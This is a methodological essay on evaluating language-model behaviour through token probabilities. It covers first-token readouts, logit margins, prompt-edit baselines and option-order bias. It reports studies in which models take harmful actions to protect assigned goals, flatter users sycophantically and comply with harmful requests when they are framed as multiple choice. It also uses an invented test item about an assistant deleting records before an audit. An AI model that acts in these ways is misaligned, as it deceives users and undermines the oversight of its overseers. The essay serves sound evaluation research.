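Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) explain in *Surface Form Competition* why a neutral-prompt score should be subtracted. Their example is a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but isn't one of the options. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong but common word such as "puddle" can score higher. They call this surface form competition, because different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed amount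 of probability.

Their correction ranks answers by

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is usually the last few words of the real prompt. A rare phrase has a low probability after both prompts, so its rarity largely cancels out, and the score measures how much more likely the question makes the phrase.

They tested this on 16 sets of questions. With the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, the correction gave the best result or tied for it on 62.5% of the sets. On others it did considerably worse than simpler rules:

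| Test | Sum | Divided by tokens | Neutral-prompt correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which a plain sum favours. In HellaSwag, the wrong answers are often strange on their own, so a good score depends more on whether the answer makes sense than on how well it fits the question.

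To check that competition between wordings was the cause, they reversed the questions in a test of cause and effect. The original questions ask which reason is likelier after "The bar closed because", and the reversed ones ask which reason makes "the bar closed" likelier. Reversing the questions means every option is scored on the same words, which removes the competition between wordings. They conclude that this competition is the main reason plain probabilities do badly, but their results give only mixed support. Accuracy with plain probabilities rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are also less natural, which may have masked a benefit.

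Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally hurt the strongest models when it did. For models trained to follow instructions, they recommend listing lettered options in the prompt and scoring the letters without any correction. For other models, they recommend leaving the options out and using the correction. Lettered options avoid most of the competition between synonyms, but their order can then affect the answer.

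Another reason to avoid the correction in tests of behaviour is that the corrected score measures how much a particular prompt raises the probability of an answer, not how probable the answer is. A model that responds cautiously to everything would score low for caution on each item, even though its users would always get cautious responses.

### Expected score and top-choice accuracy

Most multiple-choice benchmarks report top-choice accuracy, the share of questions on which the right answer scores highest. This can be far from the expected score of a model sampled at T = 1. If the right answer to every question has a probability of 0.40 and each of two wrong answers has 0.30, top-choice accuracy is 100% but the expected score is only 40%. If the right answer has 0.45 and a single wrong answer has 0.55, top-choice accuracy is zero and the expected score is 45%.

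When each answer is a single token, top-choice accuracy gives the same result as greedy decoding limited to the listed answers. Like greedy decoding, it does not register an unwanted answer that is never the most probable.

Top-choice accuracy also loses much of the statistical benefit of reading probabilities. In the evenly spread case with two possible answers, it replaces every expected score above 0.5 with 1 and every score below 0.5 with 0. The variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and the standard error with 200 items rises from 0.020 to 0.035, the same as with one sample per item. The score no longer changes from run to run, but it estimates performance on the wider pool of questions no more precisely than a single sampled run would.

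### When the first token is not the answer

Many evaluations skip the search for the answer position and read the letter probabilities at the first token of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested how often this gives the same answer as the text that the model goes on to write. They used six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families with greedy decoding, and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply. On MMLU, they told the models to reply with a single letter:

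| Model | Items where the two readouts differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Mistral 7B v0.1, reading the answer from the first token and reading it from the text give accuracies within a point of each other, but the two methods give different answers on about one question in seven. An evaluator who compared only the average accuracies would miss this disagreement and conclude that the first token was a good substitute for the text.

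They also used 414 survey questions about public issues, with no correct answer. The mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2% on these questions, in large part because the model declined to answer about half the time. The letters still had probabilities at the first token, so the readout could record an opinion that did not appear in the model's response. The same model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios. Missing a refusal is a serious error in a safety test, because refusal may be the behaviour that the test is meant to measure.

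A considerable share of the mismatch remained even without refusals. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced it in most cases but didn't eliminate it. A sample answer in the prompt could make the mismatch worse. For Llama 2 70B, the first-token readout was C about 85% of the time when the prompt showed the format with "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter first. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

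Extracting the answer from the written text can also introduce errors. In *My Answer is C*, the trained classifier agreed with human labels on 99% of test replies, but simple string matching agreed on only 55%. Verma applied three plausible extraction rules to one saved set of mathematics answers and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. A mismatch between token probabilities and text can therefore come from extraction errors, although the 99% classifier is too accurate for its errors to explain mismatches of 50%.

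*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch of 56.8%. Gemma scored 30.2% on MMLU from the first token and 50.8% from its written answers. The researchers also made small changes to the questions, such as typos and swapped words, and measured how consistent the answers were. For Gemma and Llama 2, the written answers were more consistent than the first-token answers. For Mistral 7B, which usually starts with the letter as instructed, there was little difference. Reading the answer from Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third improved consistency slightly, but the written answers were still more consistent.

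The probability on the options should reveal many of these failures. If the most likely token is one of the listed letters, a greedy reply starts with that letter, and the two readouts can differ only if the rest of the reply changes the letter's meaning. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid option but not the model's answer. "No problem, I'll delete it" would have the same effect on the record-deletion item. Evaluators can't detect such cases from the probability on the options, so they also have to read some complete replies.

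### What newer work finds

The remedy in that 2025 paper is output prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply so that the next token should be the answer. This also removes a source of noise, because the answer probabilities otherwise depend on the opening words the model happens to generate. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) repeated the same request to grade a piece of research from one to four stars. Three stars had a probability of 90% in a reply that opened in bold type and 82% in another with plain type. The probabilities sometimes differed even when the replies were identical, so fixing the opening words would not make a hosted model's probabilities exactly repeatable.

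Prefilling changes what the test measures. If the evaluator prefills "My answer is" after a yes-or-no question, a model that would have started with "I can't help with that" cannot begin that way, and the answer it gives instead may never occur in use. The probability on the options will probably rise, but partly because the evaluator has ruled out the alternatives. To support a claim about how the model behaves in use, the evaluator should also measure how often it refuses or says something else without the prefilled words.

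Verma's tests show that a mismatch between the template and the scoring position can still ruin a result with newer models. He ran Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt | Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | Generated answer | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five examples | Generated answer | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five examples | Log-probabilities of the choices | 75.8% |
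| Chat template | Letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

The first three results are within two points of each other, and one of them uses log-probabilities, so reading probabilities does not by itself cause a low score. The fourth is 56 points below the best and lower than the 25% expected from guessing. Verma attributes this to the chat template, because the first position after it did not reliably hold the answer letter. When he compared generated answers with letter probabilities on two other model families, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, so no fixed correction would work for all three models.

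*Inference for Reasoning Models* is a self-published book by a single author, so the exact figures need independent confirmation. Verma did not test why the gap varies so much, but lists the answer's position, how letters split into tokens and differences in training as possible reasons.

The Gemma4-31B-it measurements suggest how such a failure could happen. If a model puts 99.5% of its probability on an opening token that isn't an answer letter, all the letters together have at most 0.5%. Rescaling makes that small share look like a confident preference. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* also found that forcing the model to start with one of the less likely tokens made almost no difference to how often it solved the problem. So on tasks like these, the probability of an opening token is a poor guide to whether the finished answer will be right.

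Verma recommends checking a small sample by hand whenever an evaluator moves to a new model family. The evaluator can do this during step 2 of the procedure by comparing the written replies with the tokens at the chosen position and checking the probability on the options for each item. An average over the whole test is not enough, because a model may answer most items with a letter but refuse the few sensitive ones that matter most.

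## Comparing two prompts that differ in one detail

A model's probability of answering "Yes" to the record-deletion item depends on the whole prompt. To test whether one detail matters, such as whether the audit is internal or external, an evaluator can compare the probabilities after two prompts that differ only in that detail. Neither probability has any sampling noise, so even a very small effect is visible. But small effects from any other change in wording are visible too, and the evaluator has to distinguish them from the effect of the detail.

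### Pairs of texts and pairs of prompts

In BLiMP, a grammar test from 2019, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the two sentences in each minimal pair. Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, so the two in each pair are equally long and differ in at most one vocabulary item. The templates sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair share the oddity, so its effect should mostly cancel out. When 20 people judged a sample of the pairs, the majority chose the intended sentence 96.4% of the time. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) still criticises BLiMP for its implausible meanings and similar sentence structures.

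Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why the two texts have to match so closely. They write the probability of a sentence s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here m is the message a writer wants to express, g indicates whether the writer expresses it grammatically, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. A sentence can therefore be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people rarely have reason to write it. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge" because people write about one moon far more often than several. A comparison isolates grammar only if both sentences convey nearly the same message.

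Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers ignored the pairing, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length and word frequency.

With a pair of prompts, the evaluator changes the question, keeps the answers fixed, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each prompt. A general leaning towards "Yes" largely cancels out because the answer tokens are the same both times. Tests of behaviour usually need a pair of prompts because they measure how a fact about the situation changes what the model does.

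### The effect as a difference between logit margins

The logit margin after a prompt x is the logit of one answer token minus that of the other:

d(x) = z(Yes | x) − z(No | x)

A positive margin d means that "Yes" is more probable than "No". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes", rescaled so that the two answers sum to one, is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The margin equals the log-odds, ln(P(Yes)/P(No)), so an evaluator can calculate it from an interface that returns only log-probabilities. If each answer has several spellings, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of each answer's spellings and uses the totals in the same formula. With probabilities of 0.21 for "Yes" and 0.49 for "No", the margin is −0.85.

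The effect of changing prompt x into prompt x′ is the difference between the two margins:

effect = d(x′) − d(x)

An effect of 2 multiplies the odds of "Yes" by e², or about 7.4, wherever the model starts. What it does to the probability depends heavily on the starting point:

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability of "Yes" before | Probability of "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −4 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |
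| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Sampling each prompt 100 times would reveal the change from 0.50 to 0.88, but would probably not reveal the change from 0.0025 to 0.018. At the two lower rates, the expected number of "Yes" answers is 0.25 before the edit and 1.8 after it. The original prompt gives no "Yes" in 78% of such runs, and the edited prompt gives none in 16%. If the original prompt gives none, the edited one has to give at least six for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The edited prompt gives six or more about 1% of the time.

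### When to report log-odds and when to report probabilities

Log-odds are better than probabilities for testing whether a detail influences the model and for comparing that influence across items with different starting points. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs probabilities, because they show how often something will happen. In a million conversations, the change in log-odds from −6 to −4 would raise the number of unwanted answers from about 2,500 to about 18,000.

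Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, show how differently the two scales can describe one result. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, 94 dilemmas in which it could either take a harmful action or lose a goal it had been assigned. They presented each dilemma in a few lines and then again inside a fictional scenario, and read the margin in favour of harm both times. The fitted relationship was

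margin with scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin without scenario

On the log-odds scale, the scenario shifted most dilemmas towards refusal by a broadly similar amount. According to this line, the probability of harm would fall from nearly 1 to 0.97 for a dilemma with a margin of 10, and from 0.99 to 0.12 for one with a margin of 5. The scenarios added many details at once, so the result doesn't show which caused the shift.

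Jaipersaud and Creager also point out that converting the average margin to a probability doesn't generally give the average probability. Two prompts with margins of −6 and 4 have an average margin of −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27, but the average of their two probabilities is 0.49. An evaluator who needs a rate should convert each margin to a probability before averaging.

Neither scale accounts for replies other than the two answers. An edit might make the model refuse to answer far more often without changing the margin, so a report should also give the total probability of the two answers under each prompt.

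### Why a nonzero difference proves nothing

Almost any edit to a prompt changes the logits, even replacing a word with a synonym. So although token probabilities have no sampling noise, a nonzero difference between two prompts shows only that the prompts were not the same.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. The researchers either swapped the gendered words in each question or paraphrased one sentence, which changed about the same share of the tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone does not show gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers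 after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check whether the difference between two prompts' written replies exceeds sampling noise. The evaluator draws the same number of replies from each prompt and measures how far apart the two sets are, then repeatedly shuffles the replies between the sets to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. A positive result means that the two prompts lead to different replies, but the cause could still be an accident of wording.

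### Irrelevant edits as a baseline

The remedy is to measure how much the model's answers move when nothing important has changed:

1. Write the scenario in many different wordings.
2. Make the edit under study in each wording, and record the change in the margin.
3. Return to each original wording and make an irrelevant edit that changes about the same number of tokens. Record that change too.
4. Compare the two sets of changes, wording by wording. Check whether the edit under study moves the margin further than the irrelevant edit does, and whether it moves it consistently in one direction.

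The following numbers are invented. An evaluator writes the record-deletion item in eight wordings and makes three one-word edits to each. One edit changes the audit from internal to external, another changes the manager's name from David to Sarah, and an irrelevant third edit moves the audit from Tuesday to Thursday.

| Edit | Change in the margin for "Yes", by wording | Average | Average size, ignoring sign |
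|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | −0.9, −1.4, −0.3, −1.1, −0.6, −1.6, −0.2, −1.1 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| Manager's name | +0.6, −0.4, +0.8, −0.7, +0.3, +0.4, −0.6, +0.2 | +0.08 | 0.50 |
| Day of the audit | +0.5, −0.6, +0.3, −0.4, +0.7, −0.2, −0.5, +0.4 | +0.03 | 0.45 |

All 24 changes differ from zero. Across the eight wordings, changing the name moves the margin about as far as changing the day does, and in both directions. With only the third wording, however, the evaluator would seem to have strong evidence that the model is more willing to destroy records for a woman. In that wording, changing the name would raise a 0.30 probability of "Yes" to 0.49.

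The external audit moves it about twice as far as the day does, and always towards "No". Subtracting the change for the day from the change for the audit in each wording gives an average of −0.93 (95% interval −1.43 to −0.42). With differences this variable, about 14 wordings would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.5. The result would apply only to this scenario, and a claim about cover-ups in general needs many scenarios.

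The evaluator needs to measure the size of the individual changes as well as their average, because a detail can have large effects in opposite directions. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that models changed their answers when questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, were paraphrased, but gains and losses often balanced, so a test of the average change found no effect.

### What the baseline does to published results

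Yang and colleagues applied such a baseline to MedPerturb, a study reporting that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models' treatment decisions. They used its 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, four kinds of edit and two Llama models. For each edit, GPT-5.2 wrote a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. For example, to match a one-token edit, it replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

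An edit had a significantly larger effect than its matched paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests. All five were on the smaller model and involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations and the word "really". Changing or removing the patient's gender never had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues also compared the edits with sampling noise, using ten samples per prompt. The edit's effect exceeded the sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of the paraphrases.

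The size of the irrelevant edit matters a great deal. On a question about whether the patient could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens reversed 6% of the smaller model's answers, and those that changed 60% reversed 14%. When Yang and colleagues used a short added sentence as the baseline, several heavy rewrites in an uncertain tone appeared to have a significant effect, but the effect disappeared when the baseline was a more extensive paraphrase. Even these paraphrases often changed too little, because GPT-5.2 failed to match the size of most edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens. This makes the five positive results somewhat less certain.

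A baseline could also be so demanding that it hides real effects. As a check, the two models were asked whether the patient was male, and swapping the patient's gender changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far above the paraphrase baseline. A much subtler effect appeared in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would answer "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 0.6. The log-odds in this test typically ranged over tens of points, so the shift rarely changed the answer. The share of answers reversed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase.

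A detail may have an effect even when the shift it causes is not significantly larger than the baseline. Paraphrases can slightly alter the meaning, which inflates the baseline, and 100 descriptions are too few to detect small effects. On another benchmark, about decisions such as loans and job offers, describing a person as Black instead of white shifted the log-odds by as much as 1.0, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons was significantly larger than its baseline. The accurate conclusion from such a result is that the test could not separate the effect of the detail from the effect of rewording.

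### Asking the model about the sentences

An evaluator can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, or show the model both sentences and ask which is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two approaches on three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For example, given the opening "The keys to the cabinet", an evaluator can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the opening and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

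In Hu and Levy's four tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, probabilities read directly from the model nearly always gave the best results. On the grammar tasks, models did better when given both sentences together than when given each one separately. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the weaker the correlation between the answers and the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar doesn't prove that it lacks grammatical knowledge.

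Their models are now several generations old, and they tested no chat models and put no solved examples in the prompts. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. They took 88,910 multiple-choice questions from 10 datasets and had another model combine each question with each of its answer options into a statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option. They counted the option whose statement had the highest average log-probability per token as the tested model's choice, and compared it with the letter the model gave when asked the question directly.

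The smallest models often did better on the statements than on the questions. But as model size increased, accuracy on the statements rose slowly, while accuracy on the questions rose steeply and overtook it by a wide margin. Training models to follow instructions made little difference to the statement scores, but the questions overtook the statements at a smaller model size. In most models, the two most probable statements had nearly the same score, so small differences in wording could decide the choice.

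### Hidden knowledge or a different task

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's sentence probabilities could represent its competence (what it knows), while its answers to questions could represent its performance (how well it uses that knowledge). They also report the linguist Roni Katzir's objection that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. A tired person may make a mistake and correct it later, but a model's weights and the text so far fix its next-word probabilities, so extra time doesn't help it.

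Bondielli and colleagues give an explanation closer to Hu and Levy's, that instruction training mainly teaches models to turn their existing preferences into answers. This fits the small models, which rank some statements correctly but do poorly when asked the question. It can't be the whole explanation for the large models, which correctly answer many questions for which they rank the true statement below a false one. This suggests that statement probabilities don't measure everything a model knows.

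The two methods may set different tasks, which would help explain the results for large models. A model that is given the question and all the options can compare them, but one that scores each statement separately cannot. The statements also convey different messages, so according to Hu and colleagues' account, their probabilities depend partly on how often people write such messages. A model can therefore assign a higher probability to a common misconception than to an obscure fact, even if it has learned the fact.

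In a control experiment on 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues showed each model the question and all the options, then scored each option by its probability. Accuracy rose with size at about the same rate as when the models wrote their answers, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). This suggests that removing the question and the list of options caused most of the gap, not the use of probabilities. The evidence is limited because the correlation between the two scores was only 0.54, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that the slopes are equal.

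An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would delete the record should therefore ask the model, and measure the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens after each version of the prompt. Comparing the probabilities of "The assistant deleted the record" and "The assistant kept the record" would partly measure which sentence people are more likely to write.

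## Forcing a choice between listed answers

When a model has to pick from a list, the evaluator knows which tokens to look for, so the probabilities are much easier to interpret. But the wording, labels and order chosen for the options can all change the result. For example, if a model tends to pick the letter A whatever answer it labels, the score can mostly reflect that preference, even with no sampling noise.

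### Building an item

The record-deletion item can become a forced choice by ending the prompt with "A. Delete the record. B. Keep the record." and asking for a letter. The steps are:

1. Write answers that exclude each other and differ in one respect. "Delete the record" and "Keep the record and tell the auditors" differ in two, so a model that picks deletion may only be avoiding the conversation with the auditors.

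2. Match the answers in length, tone and detail. This is easy to get wrong. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, present a test of cultural values with 224 two-option scenarios. The second option averages 73 characters and the first 68, and the second contains about twice as many hedging expressions. The second option was also the one that raised the score in 129 of the 141 items where a word-based rule could tell, and the main run never swapped the order. A model that simply favours second options would therefore look more secular and more liberal than it is. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the sample size and the size of the effect.

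3. Decide whether to offer "neither" or a refusal as a further option.

4. Choose neutral labels that are single tokens. "A" and "B" carry less meaning than "Yes" and "No", though models have preferences among letters too.

5. Run every order of the options. Two options have two orders, three have six and four have 24. With four or more, evaluators often run only the rotations (ABCD, BCDA and so on), which put each answer in each position once and need four prompts instead of 24.

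6. Read the probability of each label, convert labels back into answers and average over the orders. Keep the figures for each order and the probability on the options.

### A preference for the letter

Suppose the model chooses "A" with probability 0.70 when A is the harmful answer (deleting the record). When the answers are swapped, A is the safe answer, and the model chooses it with probability 0.60. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.70 in one order and 0.40 in the other, which averages 0.55, while the letter "A" averages 0.65.

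So the model leans towards the harmful answer by 5 points and towards "A" by 15. An evaluator who ran only the first order would report a 70% preference for destroying evidence, though 15 of the 20 points above an even split would come from the lean towards "A". One who ran only the second order would report that the model prefers to keep the record. Greedy decoding would record "A" both times, which means deleting the record in the first order and keeping it in the second.

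On an exam, the evaluator can detect this bias by checking whether accuracy depends on the position of the right answer. Questions about values have no right answer, so Didenko and colleagues recommend asking each question with the options in both orders. The evaluator then checks how often the model picks each position, which should be half the time with two options, and how often swapping the options changes which one it chooses.

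"A" is also the first answer in both of these prompts, so the bias could come from the letter or the position. Prompts that list B before A would separate the two. According to the review of earlier work in *GYROval*, Zheng and colleagues did this kind of test in 2024 and found that letters mattered more than positions. On a balanced set of questions, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C. Removing the letters and scoring the answer texts reduced the bias but lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on one test and 7.0 on another. Neither telling the model that the order was random nor asking it to reason first removed the bias.

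Repeated sampling with the answers in one order reduces noise but doesn't remove the bias that the order introduces. In an experiment that Didenko and colleagues cite, GPT-4 reached 62.5% agreement when the researchers used part of a fixed budget for swapped orders, and 60.9% when they used all of it for repeats. The gain is small, but an evaluator who reads token probabilities learns nothing from repeats and can use the whole budget to test different orders and wordings.

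### Averaging probabilities or margins

An evaluator can average the probabilities from the two orders or average the logit margins. For the model above, the margins in favour of harm are 0.85 and −0.41. Their average of 0.22 converts to a probability of 0.555, so the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a second invented model with a much stronger preference for "A":

| | Harmful answer is A | Harmful answer is B | Average |
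|---|---|---|---|
| First model, probability of harm | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| First model, margin for harm | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.22 |
| Second model, probability of harm | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Second model, margin for harm | 4.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 |

The average probabilities are the same, but the second model has a much stronger preference for the harmful answer. If a preference for one letter adds a fixed amount to the margin in one order and subtracts it in the other, averaging the margins cancels it. The second model's average margin is 1.00, which would be a probability of 0.73 without the letter bias. Averaging the probabilities doesn't cancel the bias, because a strong preference for a letter largely decides the choice in both orders and pulls the average towards one half.

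The average margin is therefore better for comparing how much the content of the answers affects two models' choices. The average probability is the right figure for a product that shows users' options to the model in random order. With two orders of one item, the two averages always favour the same answer, but over several items they may favour different ones. For example, harm probabilities of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.20 average 0.46, which favours the harmless answer, but the corresponding margins average 0.61, which favours the harmful one.

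### Offering "neither" or a refusal

A forced choice between two answers doesn't distinguish a model with a mild preference from one that would normally say "it depends". Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models in *Mind the Gap*, which shares its title with the earlier study of spaces before answer letters. They asked the models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then between actions in dilemmas where the same 16 values conflict. When "Equal Preference" and "Depends" were available, the models chose one of them in 48% to 100% of the value comparisons.

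The researchers then ranked each model's values once from the abstract comparisons and once from the dilemmas, and checked whether the rankings agreed. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons improved the agreement. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, probably because weak preferences dropped out. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The analysis excluded neutral answers, so it often had too few definite choices left to rank the values.

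A neutral option shows how much of a forced preference remains when the model can choose neither answer, but it can leave little data on the preference itself if most answers are neutral. A practical solution is to run the item with and without the neutral option and report the probability of "neither" next to the forced result. If a model gives "neither" 0.65, "keep" 0.25 and "delete" 0.10, then a forced-choice probability of 0.55 for "delete" deserves very little weight.

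Leaving out a refusal option can change the behaviour under test when a model ought to refuse the request. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models harmful requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions in which every listed answer was harmful. Some models that refused the open-ended request complied with the multiple-choice version. Adding an explicit refusal option largely restored refusal for several of the more capable models, though the effect varied.

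A test of refusal should list refusal as an answer. This may overstate how often the model refuses in use, because listing the option can itself prompt a refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, conclude that a multiple-choice score doesn't show whether a model would refuse in open-ended use, and advise reporting results from both formats together.

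### Picking a label or scoring prewritten replies

Another common design shows the model only the user's message, without a list of labeled options. The evaluator writes two complete replies, computes the model's log-probability for each, and counts the more likely one as the model's choice.

Scoring prewritten replies avoids order bias, because the replies have no letters and neither comes first. It also works for models that can't follow an exam format. But a full reply contains many words unrelated to the choice, and each affects the score. The result also depends on the length correction.

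Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) used this design on a large scale in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that endorses the user's opinion and one that disagrees, stays neutral or refuses. A reply's score, S, is its log-probability divided by its number of tokens, N.

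An item counts as sycophantic if S is higher for the endorsing reply, and the sycophancy rate is the share of such items. The test covers 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities, with 150 prompts per topic in each of 38 languages. Running it on six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters gives 1,128,600 comparisons. The researchers grouped the languages by how much training data exists for them. The "zero-shot" group contains five languages that are nearly absent from instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

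| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers poorly to languages with little data, and blame tokenizers that split words in these languages into many pieces.

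### Does this separate preference from fluency?

The models write nothing, so broken grammar can't confuse a judge, which is a real advantage in Lao or Khmer. But the measure may not succeed in "completely isolating safety alignment from generative fluency", as the researchers say it does, because the average log-probability of a text also reflects how natural the text is to the model. Only the difference between the two replies' scores counts, so fluency would cancel out if the replies were equally easy to predict, but the published examples suggest that they were not.

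In all three examples, the endorsing reply opens with "Yes" and repeats much of the user's wording. When a user praises strict authoritarian governments over messy democracies, the endorsing reply repeats both phrases. The other replies introduce more new material, such as individual liberties or dietary fibre. Language models are good at predicting repeated text, and copying a word from the prompt takes much less knowledge of a language than producing a new word.

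A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose both replies have 20 tokens. The endorsing reply has 10 copied tokens with a log-probability of −0.3 each and 10 new ones at −3.0 each. The disagreeing reply has 20 new tokens at −1.5 each. The average log-probabilities are −1.65 and −1.50, so the disagreeing reply scores higher. Now suppose that in a language the model handles poorly, the log-probability of each new token is 1.0 lower and that of each copied token is the same. The averages become −2.15 and −2.50, so the endorsing reply scores higher, although the model's tendency to agree with the user has not changed.

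The rates also fit this explanation. If a model understood so little of a language that it chose almost at random, its rate would move towards 50%, and four of the six zero-shot rates are between 45% and 57%. Random choice can't explain every result, since several models passed 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Copying or real sycophancy could produce rates that high.

The correlation with word-splitting doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Splitting a word into more pieces changes N and the predictability of each piece, so it can affect the measure directly. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did better in the low-resource languages that their tokenizers handle well, but their developers had also trained them more on those languages. Two human annotators per language checked the translations, with 90% agreement, but a faithful translation can still be easier or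 harder to predict.

A better test would keep the two replies fixed and change only the user's stated opinion, so that each reply's general fluency cancels out. The replies should share an opening and avoid the user's phrases. Sampling replies in languages with competent human judges would show whether the rates correspond to anything users see. Until someone does this, the study supports the narrower claim that these models tend to assign relatively higher probability to the endorsing texts as training data becomes scarcer, which may or may not mean that a Khmer speaker gets more flattery.

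### When the format changes the answer

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of forced choice. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier papers that gave the test to language models had used prompts meant to make the models choose. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, all ten of their models gave many invalid answers. The model that picked an option most often, a version of Mistral 7B, still failed to do so about a quarter of the time, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides.

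Compliance also depended on how the prompt forced the choice. The Llama 2 models complied when told to answer only with the label, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. The two GPT-4 models resisted nearly every version of the prompt.

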